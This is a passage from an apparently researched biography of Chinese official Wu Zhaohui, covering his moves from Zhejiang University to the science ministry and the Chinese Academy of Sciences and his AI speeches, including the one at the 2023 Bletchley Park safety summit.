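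The speech was well timed, because UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, was due to vote that month on the first international standard for open science. But the examples are things most large research universities do anyway. The university's report of the speech does not mention any requirement that ZJU researchers publish their papers or data openly, which would have been a more demanding commitment. Wu's own measures of success were also at odds with open science. In 2020 he had cited nine papers in Nature, Cell and Science as a sign of ZJU's progress, at a time when those journals put most of their new papers behind a subscription.

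### The Central Committee and the end of the term

The Communist Party's 19th congress elected Wu an alternate member of its Central Committee in October 2017, and the 20th congress re-elected him in October 2022. CAS elected him an academician in November 2017.

Wu left ZJU about six weeks after that second election. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2022) reported on 5 December that he was no longer president and had become a vice minister of science and technology. The physicist Du Jiangfeng succeeded him at ZJU on 28 December. Wu had been president for about seven years and eight months, far longer than Lin before him or Du, who stayed for a little over two years.

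## Vice minister from 2022 and vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences from 2024

Wu spent about sixteen months at the Ministry of Science and Technology, from the State Council's notice of 5 December 2022 until 11 April 2024. Some profiles put the appointment in November.

A likely reason is that Wu held two posts at the ministry. In June 2023, a Chinese newspaper introduced him as both a vice minister and a member of the ministry's Leading Party group. The State Council announces only the government post, and the Party post often comes first. The ministry's leadership changed in that order during Wu's time there. South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive* reported that Yin Hejun had replaced Wang Zhigang as Party secretary while Wang was still minister, although by convention one person usually holds both jobs.

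Both dates could be right if Wu joined the Party group a few weeks before the notice. But Xinhua's report of the notice doesn't mention the Party group, and the CAS biography omits both the ministry and his presidency of ZJU. The November date is therefore unconfirmed, and 5 December is safer to use.

It is also unclear which parts of the ministry Wu supervised. Vice ministers in a Chinese ministry normally divide its work between them, but the State Council's notice gives only Wu's title. Wu's background in computer science and two best-known appearances as vice minister, both at AI events, are weak evidence that Wu supervised AI, because a ministry may send someone who knows the subject even if the relevant department does not report to them.

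Under a plan that the Party's Central Committee released in March 2023, the ministry began to report directly to the Party, according to the South China Morning Post. It remained in charge of the National Natural Science Foundation, which had funded much of Wu's early research. A list of the vice ministers' duties from before the reorganisation might not apply for the rest of Wu's term.

### The speech in Beijing, June 2023

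On 9 June 2023 Wu gave a keynote speech at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A reporter from National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, attended and wrote a summary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, later translated the summary as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. It prints the Chinese and English side by side, so readers can check the several places where the English differs from the Chinese.

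Wu's main claim was that AI should develop in combination with the human brain. He expected this to enhance people's perception and cognition and help them work more efficiently with machines. The Chinese text adds a third benefit, "aesthetic enhancement", which the translation omits. Wu had pursued the same idea in his cyborg intelligence research, and as vice minister he now presented it as an important direction for the whole field.

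He also described a world of two parts, people and physical things, gaining two more, intelligent machines and virtual information. The English version calls the result a "four-dimensional space", but "four-part" would be closer to the Chinese. Wu's scheme separates intelligent machines from ordinary equipment, so in a hospital, for example, the four parts might be the staff and patients, the building and its equipment, a program that makes diagnoses, and the patients' digital records.

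Wu predicted that AI in this four-part world would keep producing new forms of intelligence, including "superintelligence" and "fusion intelligence". These would combine the ability of living things to perceive their surroundings, learn and reason with a machine's ability to integrate, store and process information. ZJU's experts had used "superintelligence" in much the same way in their 2019 list of questions. In Western debates about AI, the word usually means a system far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field, and most of the worry is about a machine that acts on its own. The newspaper's summary doesn't define either term, though, so Wu may have meant "superintelligence" more broadly and "fusion intelligence" for the hybrid.

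He expected these new forms to become more valuable and more "disruptive". He may have meant the word as praise, since Chinese officials commonly use it that way for technologies that overturn an existing industry.

The rest of the summary is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a little over six months earlier. Wu credited it with bringing forward the era of general AI and said it combined the methods of AI's "three major schools". The summary doesn't name the schools, but Chinese textbooks usually list reasoning with symbols and rules, neural networks, and learning through action. If Wu meant these, he overstated how fully ChatGPT combines them. ChatGPT is a neural network that its developers refined with reinforcement learning, so it draws on the second school and some of the third. Explicit rules of the kind Wu once wrote into expert systems play little part in how it produces an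 answer.

Wu thought ChatGPT would change work first. People and machines would divide tasks, and the effects would fall on traditional intellectual work, such as writing and other creative jobs. In business, he expected general-purpose AI to identify what users want more quickly and precisely. According to the summary, brain-computer technology would also overturn existing interests in search engines, content and advertising. This is odd, because the immediate threat to search engines in 2023 came from chatbots, which don't need brain-computer technology. Wu may have expected his own field to have that effect, or the reporter may have combined two separate points.

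The prediction about the world economy was more pointed in Chinese than in English. In the translation, advantages in computing power, algorithms and data "may lead to future development capabilities". The Chinese is closer to a claim that whoever has those advantages may be able to take command of future development. Wu still ended by appealing for international cooperation and "open sharing", so that AI would develop healthily and benefit humanity.

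The summary refers generally to "challenges" but does not mention accidents, misuse or loss of control. This omission does not show that Wu ignored these risks, because the reporter was writing for a financial newspaper and chose the passages on jobs and business models, and CSIS describes the article as highlights. A full transcript would show whether Wu discussed safety, as he certainly did five months later.

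### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu spoke at the opening session of the AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. He shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

China expressed its commitments or positions at the summit in three easily confused forms: Wu's speech, the delegation's statements, and a declaration that China signed with the other participants.

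News reports quote Wu in English translation. He argued that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Coulter and Sandle of Reuters. He called on the world to share knowledge about AI and make the technology available to the public "on open source terms". He also offered more dialogue on AI safety and Chinese help in building an international system for governing AI.

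Other passages were about controlling AI. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a report on the website of Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quotes Wu's call for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Such a system would apply stricter tests to AI that could do more harm. He also wanted to use AI itself to help prevent risks, and said, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control."

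The quoted passages don't explain who would carry out the tests, how they would set the levels, or what would happen to a system that failed. The proposal is also hard to combine with open source. Nobody can reliably recall a model once it is available for anyone to download, so testing would have to come before release to stop a dangerous one. Some models might then never become open. The reports don't show whether Wu accepted this.

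Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) attributes the call for a greater voice for developing countries to "the Chinese delegation", which also wanted to narrow the gaps between countries in AI and in the capacity to govern it. The delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier, on 18 October, at a forum in Beijing on its Belt and Road development programme. The delegation also urged countries to give equal importance to development and security, and planned separate talks with some governments, which the article does not name.

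Wu presumably agreed with all this, but the speech and the delegation's statements are so alike that neither is much evidence of his personal views. Both include the phrase "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit" and a promise to help create an international mechanism for AI. Wu was most likely presenting an agreed government position. The brain-computer theme that ran through the June speech doesn't appear in the quotations from Bletchley.

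The third text, the Bletchley Declaration, was a joint statement. Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) says the signatories would identify the risks they all cared about, study them scientifically, and develop policies across countries to reduce them. Reuters counted more than 25 countries plus the European Union, while Time counted 29 countries. The two counts are compatible if Time counted the EU as a country.

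China's presence mattered more to most outside observers than anything Wu said. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had invited China despite criticism from his predecessor, Liz Truss, and argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the invitation was "so important" because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

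Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, was more sceptical. He told Henshall that anyone who thought the summit was bringing China and the United States together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees". Two weeks earlier, on 17 October, the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Drexel described American policy as close to economic war. He also thought China might gain from safety talks in other ways, such as by buying time for its own AI development.

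Drexel thought Wu's speech reflected the dispute. He took the passage on every country's right to develop AI as an allusion to the chip restrictions, and the defence of open release as support for something that benefited China. The second interpretation is persuasive, because Chinese chatbots were behind ChatGPT at the time and free access to other developers' models helps those trying to catch up. This interpretation also fits Wu's remark in June about the advantage of having computing power.

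The first point is less certain. A delegate from a country that had just lost access to chips might well complain about unequal rights. But Wu spoke of countries "regardless of their size and scale", which is an odd description of China but fits the smaller countries whose support Beijing wanted. He could easily have been complaining about chips and appealing to those countries at the same time. Even if Drexel is right that Wu was complaining about trade, that doesn't show that the offer to discuss safety was insincere. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar argument when he told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War while remaining on bad terms.

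Drexel replied that, at least in the view of American diplomats, China tends to subordinate even shared concerns, such as climate and space debris, to its wider contest with the United States. The Bletchley speech can't settle that disagreement, because it committed China to dialogue and some broad principles, all of which a government could keep to without changing how any Chinese company develops AI.

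### The move to the Chinese Academy of Sciences

Wu left the ministry five months after the summit. The notice of 11 April 2024, as Xinhua reported it, mentioned neither his Party post at CAS nor his new rank, so from the notice alone he appeared to be a vice minister becoming one of several vice presidents. Trivium China's *Ministry of Science and Technology gets a new vice minister*, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, identified the move as a promotion.

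The difference in rank is clearer in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Leadership*, which lists Wu second, after the president, Hou Jianguo. The four other vice presidents are all members of the Leading Party group, but Wu is the only vice president who is its deputy secretary and the only one whose entry is marked "ministerial level".

An unofficial biography names Yin Hejun as Wu's predecessor at the academy. If that is correct, Yin left the post to head the ministry, and within about a year Wu left the ministry to take the same post. Yin's move also shows that the post can lead to the top of a ministry, though one case is not enough to predict Wu's next move.

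At the academy, Wu has worked on plans for its institutes and on the affairs of its elected members. In April 2025, the academy's planning bureau reported that Wu had visited several institutes to look into planning and reform. The academy had begun drafting its part of the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 six weeks earlier, so the visits were probably part of that work.

On 9 July 2026 Wu, himself a CAS academician, chaired the full session of the academicians' general assembly, with 573 members present, according to 中国科学报, the academy's newspaper. He did so as secretary-general of the executive committee of the Presidium of Academic Divisions, the body that leads the membership side of CAS. Hou gave the main report, which covered changes to how the academy elects its members and supervises them afterwards. The assembly also elected members' representatives to a new presidium, but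 the newspaper's account does not make clear whether Wu would remain secretary-general.

The same day, Wu also spoke at the launch of a set of publications and events from the "national science and technology think tank", the name for the academy's work as an adviser to the state. 中国科学报 reports that he gave the think tank three tasks: to guide the development of science, to improve how the country governs it, and to strengthen China in technological competition. He linked all three to scientific self-reliance, quite a different emphasis from the open sharing he had recommended at Bletchley Park. The audience was also different, and a government can want both foreign cooperation and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

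Wu still held both CAS posts on 13 November 2026, when he chaired the academy's meeting on the Fifth Plenum. The plenum, a full session of the Party's Central Committee, had adopted a decision on stricter discipline within the Party. According to a summary in 中国科学报, Wu told the institutes to study the decision quickly, deal with misconduct and corruption together, and keep research honest. He also wanted them to turn this effort into progress on the academy's main task of taking the lead in key areas of science and technology.

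The newspaper's accounts of these meetings contain no remarks by Wu about AI, either as a tool for scientists or as a risk. The meetings were about Party discipline and the academy's advisory work, so the accounts can't show whether his views have changed since Bletchley Park.

Wu's seat on the Central Committee is slightly less certain than his posts at CAS. In mid-2026 the CAS biography still described him as a current alternate member of the 20th Central Committee, but the Fifth Plenum could since have made him a full member. The report of the November meeting gives only his titles at the academy. Because it shows that he was still in office after the plenum, a removal is unlikely. A promotion could be checked in the plenum's communiqué.
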